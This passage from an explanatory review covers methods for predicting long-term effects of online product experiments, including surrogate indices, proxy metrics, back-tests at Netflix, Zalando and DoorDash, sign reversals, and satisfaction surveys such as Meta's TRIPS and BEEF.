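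Comparability was also easier to achieve in the study than it would be in practice, because the old data came from the same programme, state and years. An analyst in 1990 could not have used those data, since nobody yet knew the nine-year outcomes in Los Angeles either. A real forecast would have had to rely on data about an earlier group of people in an earlier job market. Platforms have the same difficulty on a shorter timescale, because a model that predicts retention after a year must learn from users who were active more than a year ago.

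### How large the bias could be

Athey and colleagues also calculate how far the true effect could be from the index if an assumption fails. An employment rate must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits the error. With six quarters of data, the nine-year effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points without the surrogacy assumption, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without the comparability assumption. Both ranges include zero, so we can't tell from either whether the programme helped. For an outcome with no upper or lower limit, the data alone would put no limit on the error.

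The ranges become more useful if a team is willing to limit the possible violation. Suppose that users in the treatment and control groups with the same surrogates can differ by at most c in their average long-term outcome. The bias is then no larger than

c × E[ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))] / [ρ(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the share of users in the treatment group and ρ(S) is that share among users with surrogate values S. (This version leaves out background characteristics.) Most product changes alter behaviour only slightly, so a user's surrogates reveal almost nothing about which group they were in. The fraction is then close to 1, and the bias can be almost as large as c.

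For the notifications, a c of 0.05 gives a range of 0.01 to 0.11, so the change still looks beneficial. A c of 0.08 gives −0.02 to 0.14. The team can report that a direct harm of more than 0.06 active weeks would outweigh the predicted gain, and ask whether annoyance could plausibly reduce activity by that much. This is more informative than the index's own confidence interval because it draws attention to the error that more data won't reduce. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) develop another version, in which analysts specify how strongly the treatment and the outcome remain related among people with the same surrogates. If they can't specify this, the method gives a range of possible effects.

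### Permanent changes

After job training ends, its later effects can plausibly pass through the work and earnings that soon follow. A new ranking algorithm, however, stays in place and keeps affecting users after the company has measured the surrogates. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, argue that surrogacy can't reasonably hold in such cases. The old data show how people behave under the old product, so the index effectively estimates the effect of using the new algorithm only until the test ends.

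A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of an app's users are active in any week. Under the old design, 90% of active users remain active the next week, and 10% of inactive users return. A new design lowers the share of active users who remain active to 89%. The company runs a two-week test, and its surrogate is whether each person is active at the end.

| Week | True effect on share active (points) | Index's prediction from week 2 (points) |
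|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| 26 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

Under the old design, activity soon recovers after a drop as people return, so the index predicts no lasting harm from the drop under the new design. But the new design keeps driving people away, and the app eventually loses almost 5% of its active users.

Tran and colleagues, who work at Netflix and Cornell University, instead learn from the experiment how each version moves people from one state to another. In the example, two weeks of data are enough to estimate the 89% and the 90%, given enough users. Applying each figure week after week leads to the correct forecast of −2.4 points. In general, they calculate the value of each state as

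value of state = expected outcome now + γ × expected value of next state

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. They do this for users who always have the new version and for users who never have it, then compare the two. This approach comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to estimate the total reward that a strategy will earn. It doesn't need surrogacy or old data.

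It needs two other assumptions instead. The Markov property means that a person's next state depends only on their current state and which version they have. Stationarity means that the difference between the two versions follows the same rules after the test as during it. Overall activity may change, during a holiday for example, as long as it changes equally for both groups.

Both can fail when users grow annoyed slowly. Someone who has received daily notifications for three months and someone who started receiving them yesterday may both count as active, even if the first is much closer to leaving. To tell them apart, the model would have to include annoyance in the user's state, and click logs may contain no measure of it. A two-week test also can't reveal whether the 89% will fall to 85% as people tire of the design, much as Google's users tired of ads.

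*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* takes a related approach, chaining short forecasts together with what it calls longitudinal surrogates. Suppose a company runs a two-week test and wants to know the effect in week six. It learns from the treatment group how behaviour at the start of a fortnight predicts behaviour at the end, while the new version remains in place. It uses this relation to forecast week four from week two, and a similar one to forecast the outcome in week six from week four. It then does the same for the control group and subtracts that group's forecast from the treatment group's to estimate the effect.

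Here the treatment may keep acting throughout, but its effects in one fortnight must influence later fortnights only through the surrogates measured in between. The relation between one fortnight and the next must also stay the same, though a looser version of this assumption allows it to change if it changes in parallel for both groups.

The researchers tried the method on two experiments, each with more than a million users, in the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app. One experiment added recently used mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, to people's search history. The researchers used the early part of each experiment to forecast the rest. Averaged over both experiments, the bias of the forecasts was 59.8% lower than with two standard methods, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. However, the researchers claim only that mean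 squared error, which includes noise as well as bias, did not increase, so the individual forecasts may not have been much closer to the truth.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that the usual assumptions fail on a real platform. It examined 196 experiments at the food delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relations were linear, treatment effects would carry forward from the first 20 days to day 55 in the same way as the metrics themselves. The effects did not (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the difference). The test doesn't show which assumption failed. Hartog and colleagues instead predict the long-term effect from the effects seen in similar past experiments.

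### When teams optimise the surrogate

An index that has worked well can stop working once teams try to raise it. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If the old data come from informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help, since people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly. Athey and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, which is harder when there are several tests.

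A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave a similar example. A platform might find that people active on day 7 are more likely to be active on day 60, and then start sending a notification every seven days. More people will open the app on day 7, but day-7 activity originally predicted day-60 activity because people came back of their own accord.

This can happen even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a team uses the earlier index to choose how many extra notifications to send each week. Each additional notification brings fewer extra visits and more annoyance than the last.

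| Extra notifications per week | Increase in first-week visits | Predicted gain in active weeks | Loss from annoyance | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.19 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely wherever a company can push users harder. With one extra notification, the index has the right sign and is only slightly too high. A company that tested the index on changes of this size would reasonably conclude that it worked, but would choose the most harmful of the four options if it then used the index to pick the best one.

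Refitting the model on recent data may not help. Most visits still come from people's ordinary habits, so users who visit more will tend to stay longer, and the coefficient may remain close to 0.6 even when the visits that notifications add have no effect on how long users stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments. They also warn that an index suited to notifications may mislead when applied to ranking, and that one learned from old notification tests can become outdated as the notifications change. Companies such as Netflix have checked short-term forecasts against longer experiments, but these checks apply to a new tactic only if it affects users in the same way as the changes already tested.

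## How well surrogates have predicted long-term results

Netflix has published one of the largest checks of this kind. Its researchers used 200 past A/B tests with 1,098 test arms (the different versions that users received) to compare two ways of deciding what to launch. One used the effects measured at day 63, and the other used predictions of those effects based on only the first 14 days of data.

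The predictions came from autosurrogates, which are short-term versions of the long-term metric. For example, if the long-term metric is average use over nine weeks, the autosurrogate is average use over the first two weeks, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The prediction and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues cite this result as evidence that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign.

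The researchers also looked at launch decisions, counting an arm as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Of the arms that qualified on the surrogate, 79% also qualified at day 63 (its precision). Of the arms that qualified at day 63, 65% had qualified on the surrogate (its recall). None of the arms that qualified on the surrogate turned out to be harmful. Netflix already had the nine-week results, so the study is a back-test and doesn't record any warning from the surrogate before a real launch.

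### What 95% agreement means

Most product changes have little effect, so high agreement is easy to achieve. If the three percentages all describe the same arms, together they show roughly how easy it was here.

A rule that launched nothing would have agreed with the day-63 launch decision at least 90% of the time. Suppose that 100 arms qualified at day 63. With a recall of 65%, the surrogate found 65 of them and missed 35. With a precision of 79%, it must have launched about 82 arms in total, including 17 that didn't qualify, for a total of 52 disagreements. Only about 5% of the 1,098 arms, or 55, produced a disagreement of any kind, so at most about 105 arms, just under 10%, can have qualified.

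The precision and recall are more useful. A company that relied on the surrogate would have missed about a third of the changes that a nine-week test supported. It would have lost some improvements, but those misses would not have harmed users.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the day-63 result itself. If a nine-week test has 80% power to detect an effect, a repeat of the test would miss that effect one time in five, so a surrogate can't be expected to match the day-63 result perfectly.

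But the study's 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which also made agreement more likely, because a chance difference between the groups in those two weeks affects both results. If the noise were independent from one day to the next, the errors in the two estimates would have a correlation of √(14/63), or 0.47. A change with no effect that happened to look significantly positive at day 63 would then also look significantly positive at day 14 about 17% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the two results shared no data. The real correlation was probably higher, because people who use a service heavily in one week tend to do so in the next.

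This is fine if a company cares about the average over 63 days, because the first 14 days are part of that average. But it makes the study weaker evidence about retention a year later, since two weeks are less than 4% of a year.

The absence of harmful launches is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the calculation above, using the surrogate led to at most about 86 launches. Even if the arms were independent, zero harmful launches out of 86 would be consistent with a true rate of harmful launches of up to about 3.5%. Harms too small to detect by day 63 would also have been missed.

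Some effects take much longer than nine weeks to develop fully. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, in which the company changed the ad load of more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. An effect that approaches its final size with a half-life of 90 days reaches only 38% of that size by day 63. Netflix's method would also count a prediction as correct if the effect reversed in its third month, as the effect in Facebook's minimal integrity holdout may have done.

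### When the short-term metric is enough

The experts at the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to beat. If it already leads to the right decision most of the time, a more elaborate index has little room to improve on it. But the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which is a less demanding test than whether they predict the size of the effect. A company also needs to know that size when a change has costs.

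They also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a number moved. If an index uses 50 behaviours and a complicated model, an analyst may be unable to explain a drop, and people stop trusting the index. A simple metric makes it easier to notice that a gain came from, say, repeated clicks on a confusing button.

Sometimes there is no obvious autosurrogate. A two-week test can't measure the share of people who are active in a month, and a travel site may see too few bookings in that time to learn much. The experts also thought that autosurrogates could do badly for new products, radical redesigns, and platforms where revenue and engagement conflict. The Bing bug is an extreme example, since following a revenue autosurrogate would have meant launching the broken search engine.

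### Predictions from observational data

Companies usually fit a surrogate index to observational data, meaning data on how people behaved outside any experiment. The clearest test of this approach on long-term outcomes comes from development economics. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared the actual long-term effects of programmes in nine long-running randomised trials with the effects a surrogate index would have predicted. They varied the surrogates, the prediction method and the source of the observational data.

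With every method used, the index underestimated positive long-term effects, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. But its standard errors were on average 52% of those from the real long-term results. Matching that precision with the long-term results would take 3.7 times as many people.

Whether the extra precision is worth the bias depends on the size of the experiment. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a bias of 0.05 standard deviations outweighs the gain in precision once each group has more than about 600 people. Online experiments are far bigger than that, so the gain in precision is less likely to justify the bias. But their effects are also much smaller, and the bias would probably shrink with them, so the 0.05 figure shouldn't be applied directly to an app.

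Bernard and colleagues suggest two causes for the bias: the index may have lacked some important surrogates, and its prediction model may have been biased. They propose treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. This makes sense for development programmes, which try to help people in several ways at once, because an index that misses one of those ways will underestimate the benefit. The assumption is dangerous for online platforms, where the index can miss a harm. In the earlier notification example, it missed users' annoyance, so its estimate was too high.

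They also found that the bias didn't depend on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the observational data. A team therefore can't choose a trustworthy index simply by picking the model that best predicts which users will stay.

Goli and colleagues used Pandora's 21-month trial to test observational methods. They estimated the effect of ad load from the experiment, then tried to estimate it without using the random assignment. They used ordinary regression, comparisons of the same listeners over time, detailed statistical controls and instrumental variables, a method that relies on some outside influence on ad load. The resulting estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, implying that playing more ads would reduce the number of people paying for the ad-free service. In the experiment, playing more ads increased that number.

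Ad load on Pandora depends partly on who listeners are and what they do. Advertisers choose their audiences and limit how often one person hears the same ad. When Pandora has no suitable ad, it plays more music, so people who listen for many hours may run out of eligible ads and hear fewer per hour. An analyst who saw that heavy listeners heard fewer ads could mistake this pattern for an effect of ads on listening. This may be one reason the observational methods considerably overstated how much ads reduced listening.

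Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads, so their comparison doesn't directly test a surrogate index, but it is relevant because an index's coefficients usually come from the same kind of data. If detailed controls couldn't separate the effect of ads from differences between listeners, they may also fail to separate the effect of an extra visit from differences in free time.

Two organisations at the workshop reported that, in A/B tests, effects on their observational indices correlated highly with the actual long-term effects and usually led to the same launch decisions. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that such checks often use so few long experiments that they have little power to detect a problem.

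### Why learning from past experiments is difficult

A platform that has run enough long experiments can use them instead of observational data. It records each experiment's short-term and long-term effects and estimates how the long-term effect changes with the short-term one. The experts preferred this approach wherever possible. Random assignment changes the short-term metric independently of users' free time, so the experiments can serve as instrumental variables.

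Fitting a line to a plot of estimated long-term effects against estimated short-term effects brings back the confounding that the experiments were meant to remove. Both estimates come from the same users, so chance differences between the treatment and control groups affect both.

Sigerson and colleagues suggest using placebo experiments to see this. An analyst randomly reshuffles the treatment and control labels of users in a real experiment, so the true difference between the groups is zero. By chance, one group will contain slightly more people with free time, who visit more in the first week and stay active longer. If the analyst repeats this a thousand times and plots the group differences in first-week visits against those in how long users stay active, the points will fall around a sloping line, even though no treatment caused the pattern.

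The slope of that line is the ordinary association between the two metrics across users, which was 0.6 active weeks per visit in the notification example. Suppose that a visit caused by a product change really adds only 0.1. In a mixture of real effects and noise, the expected slope is

slope = r × 0.1 + (1 − r) × 0.6

where r is the share of the variation in measured short-term effects that reflects real differences between the changes. (This assumes that the changes affect long-term activity only through visits.)

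| Share of variation that is real | Estimated value of a visit (active weeks) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 0% (placebo experiments) | 0.60 |

If only 20% of the variation is real, the platform will value a visit at five times its true worth. Adding more experiments of the same size won't help, because the estimate will converge on the wrong value. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard instrumental-variables method has the same problem, which gets worse when most experiments barely move the metrics. Bigger experiments do help. Four times as many users in each would cut the noise variance to a quarter, raise the real share of the variation from 20% to 50%, and lower the estimate to 0.35.

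### Removing the shared noise

Experiment splitting removes the shared noise without needing more users. The analyst randomly divides the users in each experiment into two halves, A and B, each with its own treatment and control groups. Both halves have the same true effects, but their accidents are independent. The analyst then calculates

slope = Cov(short-term effect in A, long-term effect in B) / Cov(short-term effect in A, short-term effect in B)

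where Cov is the covariance across experiments, a measure of how far two quantities move together. In placebo experiments, both covariances would be zero on average, so the false relationship disappears. In the notification example, the estimate would approach 0.1 as the number of experiments grew. Bibaut and colleagues use more general versions of this idea. Their method can also allow for effects that bypass the main surrogates, if other measurements can stand in for those effects.

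Another method is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Analysts can use the association between two metrics across millions of users to estimate very precisely how much shared noise to expect in an experiment of a given size. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), from Netflix, develops estimators of this kind, and researchers at Google and Booking.com have built others. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Meta also uses its experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-term changes in new experiments. The model includes regularisation, a penalty that reduces how much it fits noise.

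All these methods need a collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. To learn an index purely from experiments, a company needs at least as many experiments as the index has components, and in practice many more. The experiments also have to resemble the change whose effect the company wants to predict.

How much removing noise helps also depends on how the company will use the result. A company choosing between candidate proxies needs to rank them correctly, and may not need the exact value of each one. *The Noise Is the Signal*, from the online fashion retailer Zalando, finds that removing the shared noise can make this ranking worse.

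In the paper's example, the true effects of proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the north star, and those of proxy B have a covariance of 0.8, so A is the better proxy. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values but shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably as before.

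This works only if better proxies tend to have more shared noise, as they did in Zalando's archive of 262 experiments. Splitting each experiment's customers into separate halves gave a measure of proxy quality free from shared noise. Ranking the 69 candidates by this measure gave a similar order to ranking them by shared noise alone, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method put a pair of proxies in the right order 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. A milder method that corrected only for noise in the proxy itself did best, at 85.4%.

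The disagreement with Netflix's methods is smaller than it appears. Only about 10% of the variation in Zalando's measured north star effects was real, whereas the simulations in the Netflix paper assumed more than 97% was. Subtracting noise is much more useful when so much of the variation is real. Zalando's data also contained less information than the number of experiments suggests, because a few large effects dominated them. For the median candidate, they were about as informative as ten experiments of equal weight.

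Another weakness of the uncorrected ranking is that it credits a proxy when people who score highly on it also tend to be valuable customers. Clicks would rank well for that reason, even though a clickbait headline adds clicks without adding value. Zalando's archive covers changes its teams had already tried, so it can't show what would happen if they started optimizing for the top-ranked proxy.

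### Back-testing the decision itself

A company can also compare decision rules by estimating which would have produced the best results in its past experiments, without having to work out how a proxy works. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix did this with 123 tests of changes to its product, such as improvements to recommendation algorithms.

The researchers divided the users in each test into several parts. They used a launch rule to pick a winning arm from all but one part, then measured that arm's north star in the remaining part. They repeated this with each part in turn and added up the gains across all the tests. Using different users for the decision and the measurement keeps the chance results that helped an arm win from inflating its measured gain. In Zalando's archive, scoring the uncorrected method on the same customers used to make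 its decisions more than doubled its apparent reward, from 0.249 to 0.562.

Netflix compared its existing proxy with a new one learned from past experiments. The best rule chose the arm with the largest gain in the new proxy, as long as either proxy had improved significantly. It would have increased the total gain in the north star metric by an estimated 33%. Managers adopted it, and by February 2025 Netflix had calculated the new metric for 257 tests.

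This is good evidence that a company can improve its proxies, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so a difference this large could plausibly have arisen by chance. The researchers also tried several other rules that they left out of the paper, and picking the best of several rules introduces another winner's curse, which splitting the users doesn't remove. The back-test could count only the effects on the north star recorded in the original tests, so it would miss any harm that developed later.

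Netflix's more recent work suggests that a larger experiment can make a proxy more likely to mislead. In Chou's simulations, a company launches a change whenever the proxy improves significantly. Even if true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8, a change with no effect on the north star may still have a real effect on the proxy, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect it. With Chou's numbers, the company would launch such a change about 28% of the time with 1,000 users in each group, and about 45% of the time with 20,000. An ordinary significance test on the north star would keep this error at 5%.

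Chou's blend of the two metrics reduces this risk by giving the north star more weight as the experiment grows. Chou applied it to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. With fewer than about two million users per arm, the best blend used only clicks. At the median size of five million, it gave plays a weight of 48%, and at 25 million, about 90%. Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) for the related point that larger experiments can use proxies that are less sensitive but closer to the goal.

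A blend protects a company only against harms that show up in the north star metric during the test. Plays are closer than clicks to what Netflix wants, but they are still a short-term measure of whether people will keep subscribing.

### Scoring a proxy's reliability

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes giving each proxy a reliability score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

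C is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, measures how often the proxy's effect has the wrong sign within a particular group of users. This matters because notifications might please regular users while driving occasional ones away.

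Amudala tested the score on 80 simulated experiments made from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on short videos. The best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome on 98.4% of launch decisions, averaged across the two datasets, which is higher than Netflix's 95%. But this result is almost no evidence that the proxies work, because launching every change without looking at any data would have achieved the same score. The long-term outcome favoured launching all 50 changes in the advertising data and 29 out of 30 in the video data.

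Amudala made the advertising experiments by randomly dividing a single large trial into 50 parts, so the true effect was the same in every part. The correlation of 0.42 between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects can therefore only have come from shared noise, as in a placebo experiment. Because this correlation has most of the weight in the score, proxies score higher for sharing the noise that Netflix's methods are designed to remove.

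The fragility rate compares the proxy's effect in one group with the long-term effect on all users, so it can count a correct result as a failure. This happens, for example, if a change harms occasional users and the proxy correctly falls among them. For the best proxy, 68% of the group results were "fragile" in the video data, compared with 13% in the advertising data. A team could use these figures to decide which groups to examine more closely, but would have to measure long-term effects in each group to learn whether the proxy was wrong.

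### How often effects change sign

Most of the experts at the workshop did not think reversals from short-run to long-run effects were a common concern. They thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make interesting stories. If effects rarely reversed, a company could accept some error in its surrogates, because most mistakes would be about the size of an effect, not its direction.

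They identified three areas where reversals are more likely. The first is content quality, which covers the cases from Bing, YouTube and Facebook's integrity holdout. The second is what they called "hyper monetization" in games, where a company earns more from its players at first and then loses revenue as they leave. The third is pricing.

At Airbnb, the results of pricing tests can reverse because of when guests book. A host may do best by starting with a high price months ahead and lowering it as the date approaches. Early in a test of this strategy, guests booking far in advance see higher prices and make fewer bookings. The unsold nights haven't yet been discounted, so a short test includes the early losses but not the later sales. The reversal doesn't come from a change in guests' opinion of the product, and an analyst who understands the booking cycle can correct for it. Airbnb's pricing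 experiments typically last four months.

In experiments on quality and monetisation, the reversal of a short-term gain usually depends on users learning. A platform can collect a click or a payment immediately, but users take time to decide that the service has become worse. A low average rate of reversal across all experiments is therefore little reassurance for teams that rank content or set prices, because it includes many changes to buttons, layouts and infrastructure that give users little reason to change their habits.

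Even if only 1% of the 4,781 changes that Google launched in Search in 2023 had raised its metrics and later harmed its users, that would have been about 48 changes. The 1% is only an illustration, since no one has published the real rate.

The public evidence that reversals are rare is limited, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. Much of it comes from the Netflix study, which followed effects for only nine weeks, and from Microsoft, which found no reversal that was significant in both directions. That standard would miss a change with a clear early gain and a later loss too small to detect. The workshop collected expert opinion and published examples, but didn't count outcomes in a representative set of experiments.

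Which reversals a company can see also depends on when it ends its tests. Companies are especially likely to end a test early when the results are obviously bad, so they miss changes that look harmful for two weeks but would have helped after six months. YouTube and Facebook discovered such gains because they continued with changes that had reduced watch time or time spent. When a change produces an early gain, the company usually launches it and ends the test, and can then detect a later loss only if it has kept a holdout group.

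This also affects the surrogates that companies learn from their long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that these experiments provide more evidence about changes that looked good than about those that looked bad, so a company has to assume that its surrogate works equally well for both. Experts may also have kept some of the experiments running because of information that the surrogate doesn't include.

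It is therefore hard to say whether the published record makes reversals look too common or too rare. Interesting cases are more likely to be published, but other reversals go undetected because experiments stop early or have no holdout. The experts' opinion deserves some weight because they have seen far more internal results than any outsider, but their employers mostly stop measuring before a slow reversal would appear.

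A short-term result can also lead to a bad decision when the effect keeps the same sign. Pandora's heaviest ad load reduced listening by about 0.8% in the first month and 2.9% in the last, so a team willing to lose 1% of listening for more revenue would have approved it after a month and regretted it later. Someone counting only sign reversals would class this short-term test as a success.

Sigerson and colleagues call for a more systematic catalogue of how effects develop over time, covering ordinary changes as well as major ones. To avoid the selection problem, a platform would have to choose experiments at random and keep them running regardless of early results. If it followed 300 of them for a year and found no reversals, it could be 95% confident that the true reversal rate was below about 1%. Each experiment would need enough users to establish the sign of the long-term effect. The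 platform would still need to stop experiments that were causing serious harm, which would remove some experiments with poor early results from the sample, but far fewer than companies remove now.

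## Satisfaction and experience surveys

A company can use holdouts and surrogates to measure whether people keep using a product but, as with Pinterest's badges, not whether they are glad they do. The obvious way to find out is to survey them.

An item-level survey asks about one piece of content, for example whether a post was worth the user's time. A user-level survey asks about a person's whole experience or attitude, such as how satisfied they are with Facebook or whether anyone has bullied them on Instagram. Platforms mostly use item-level answers to improve their ranking algorithms, and user-level answers to judge launches and holdouts.

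### From a few answers to a ranking signal

A platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of the posts people see, so it has to predict the other answers. It does this in three steps:

1. Show the question alongside a random sample of posts in people's feeds.
2. Train a model to predict the answers from features of the post, the user and the user's past engagement.
3. Run the model on every post that might appear in a feed, then use the prediction in the ranking formula or average it across users as an experiment metric.

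Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used item-level surveys. YouTube has said publicly that it predicts survey responses for all its users.

Surveys about individual posts become less representative at each step. Random sampling avoids one weakness of likes and comments, which come mostly from a small share of users. But if the platform samples posts rather than people, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week is still ten times as likely to be asked a question as someone who sees 100. The sample also contains only posts that the existing algorithm ranked high enough to show. Many people ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

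The prediction step loses the most information. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest is unpredictable because the same person might answer differently tomorrow. A weak prediction can still help with ranking. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will get actual answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 for a perfect model. However, several platforms found that the same model worked better on some subjects than others, so one that does well on cat videos may do badly on politics.

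Predicted answers are riskier as an experiment metric, because they are then a surrogate index with all its assumptions. If a search engine's model had learned that people who click more are usually more satisfied, the Bing bug would have raised predicted satisfaction along with clicks. By the rule for surrogate indices, a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers makes the error bars only a fifth as wide as those from real answers by the same number of users, so the misleading gain would look very precise. A company can avoid this by ranking with predictions but judging the result with real answers from the treatment and control groups.

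### Wording and the response scale

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. Several workshop participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Several also said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and most posts that easily meet it get the same score as those that barely do. If people call 95% of posts worthwhile, the answers can help identify the worst 5% but are almost no help in ranking the rest. YouTube has tried to spread answers out by using a scale with four positive options out of five.

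Platforms often test several survey wordings before choosing one. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that they compare the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitive content, which leads them to awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". The workshop participants noted that this can help a platform justify an unpopular decision to demote certain posts, since it can point to what users said. But it makes the survey a poor independent check, because a company that keeps only the questions whose answers agree with its classifiers discards those that might have shown the classifiers to be wrong.

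### People who don't answer

If unhappy users are twice as likely as other users to answer a survey, it will overstate how many users are unhappy. In an A/B test, this non-response bias affects both groups, so the difference between them may still be about right. But the comparison becomes unreliable when the change being tested affects who answers.

Satisfaction surveys are most misleading when a change drives people away. Suppose 90% of users would rate a service 4.2 out of 5 and the other 10% would rate it 2.2, for an average of 4.0. If half of the unhappy group leaves, the average among those remaining rises to 4.09. With a standard deviation of about one point, that is an increase of 0.09 standard deviations, larger than almost any that a ranking change produces by making people happier. In the Pandora study, departed listeners could be counted as zero hours of listening, but a missing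 satisfaction score has no such natural value. A company can email people who have left, or at least check that the treatment and control groups have equal numbers of active users and similar response rates before it trusts the averages.

### How many answers a test needs

For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, the sample-size formula used for guardrails reduces to

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

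where d is the effect in standard deviations. Only people who respond count towards n. The last column of the table assumes that 2% do, so the company has to ask 50 times as many people as it needs answers.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People to ask per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 78,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

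Ranking changes typically move broad attitudes, such as well-being or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Cunningham and colleagues also report that most ranking changes moved satisfaction with the platform too little to detect reliably, and that probably only the largest platforms have enough users to try. Even a survey of 100,000 people about Facebook's 2018 ranking change found no difference in general well-being. An internal Facebook document from 2020 concluded that sentiment metrics were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

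These null results are weak evidence that ranking does no harm. A loss of 0.4 standard deviations among a tenth of users would lower the overall average by only 0.04, and most tests would miss it. Surveying a holdout group is more likely to detect losses that have accumulated over many launches. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys on individual launches or on holdouts.

Researchers can reduce the number of answers they need by surveying the same people before and after the change. If the two sets of answers have correlation ρ, adjusting for the first set multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ². For a stable attitude with a correlation of 0.9, this cuts 6,300 answers per group to about 1,200. Surveying the same people is harder with a pop-up question, because most people who answer in June did not answer in May.

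The other option is to ask about something the change could plausibly affect. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". The platform could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers, but raising their general well-being was much harder.

### Asking about bad experiences

Meta's long-running survey of this kind is TRIPS, the "tracking reach of integrity problems survey". It asks Facebook and Instagram users whether they have had particular bad experiences, such as being bullied or seeing nudity or misinformation. Meta tracks the share who say it happened in the past seven days. These answers can reveal harm that a classifier misses. For example, a comment that looks harmless to a moderator may be part of a campaign by someone the victim knows from school.

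In a 2020 experiment, Instagram compared ordinary users with a holdout group to measure the effect of recent product changes after launch. The changes had reduced how severe people said bullying was, but not how many people reported it. A count of deleted comments would not have distinguished the severity of bullying from the number of people who experienced it.

In mid-2021, Instagram's researchers ran a broader survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It became public through Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety executive who had returned as a consultant. A court exhibit by Instagram (2024) contains the internal presentation. The survey asked about 22 problems, some of them also in TRIPS, and offered the same three answers: yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, or no. The researchers surveyed people with the current version of the app and a holdout group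 that had not received that half-year's well-being changes.

The survey's planners chose a sample size that could detect a difference of one percentage point between the two groups. Detecting a fall from 11% to 10% takes about 14,700 answers to each question per group. Each person saw only five of the 22 questions, so the survey needed roughly 65,000 respondents per group. It reached almost 240,000 people, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

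The presentation reports three significant differences. People with the current version were less likely than people in the holdout to have seen disturbing violence or had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. Surveys are supposed to warn of problems like the last one, though this warning came after launch.

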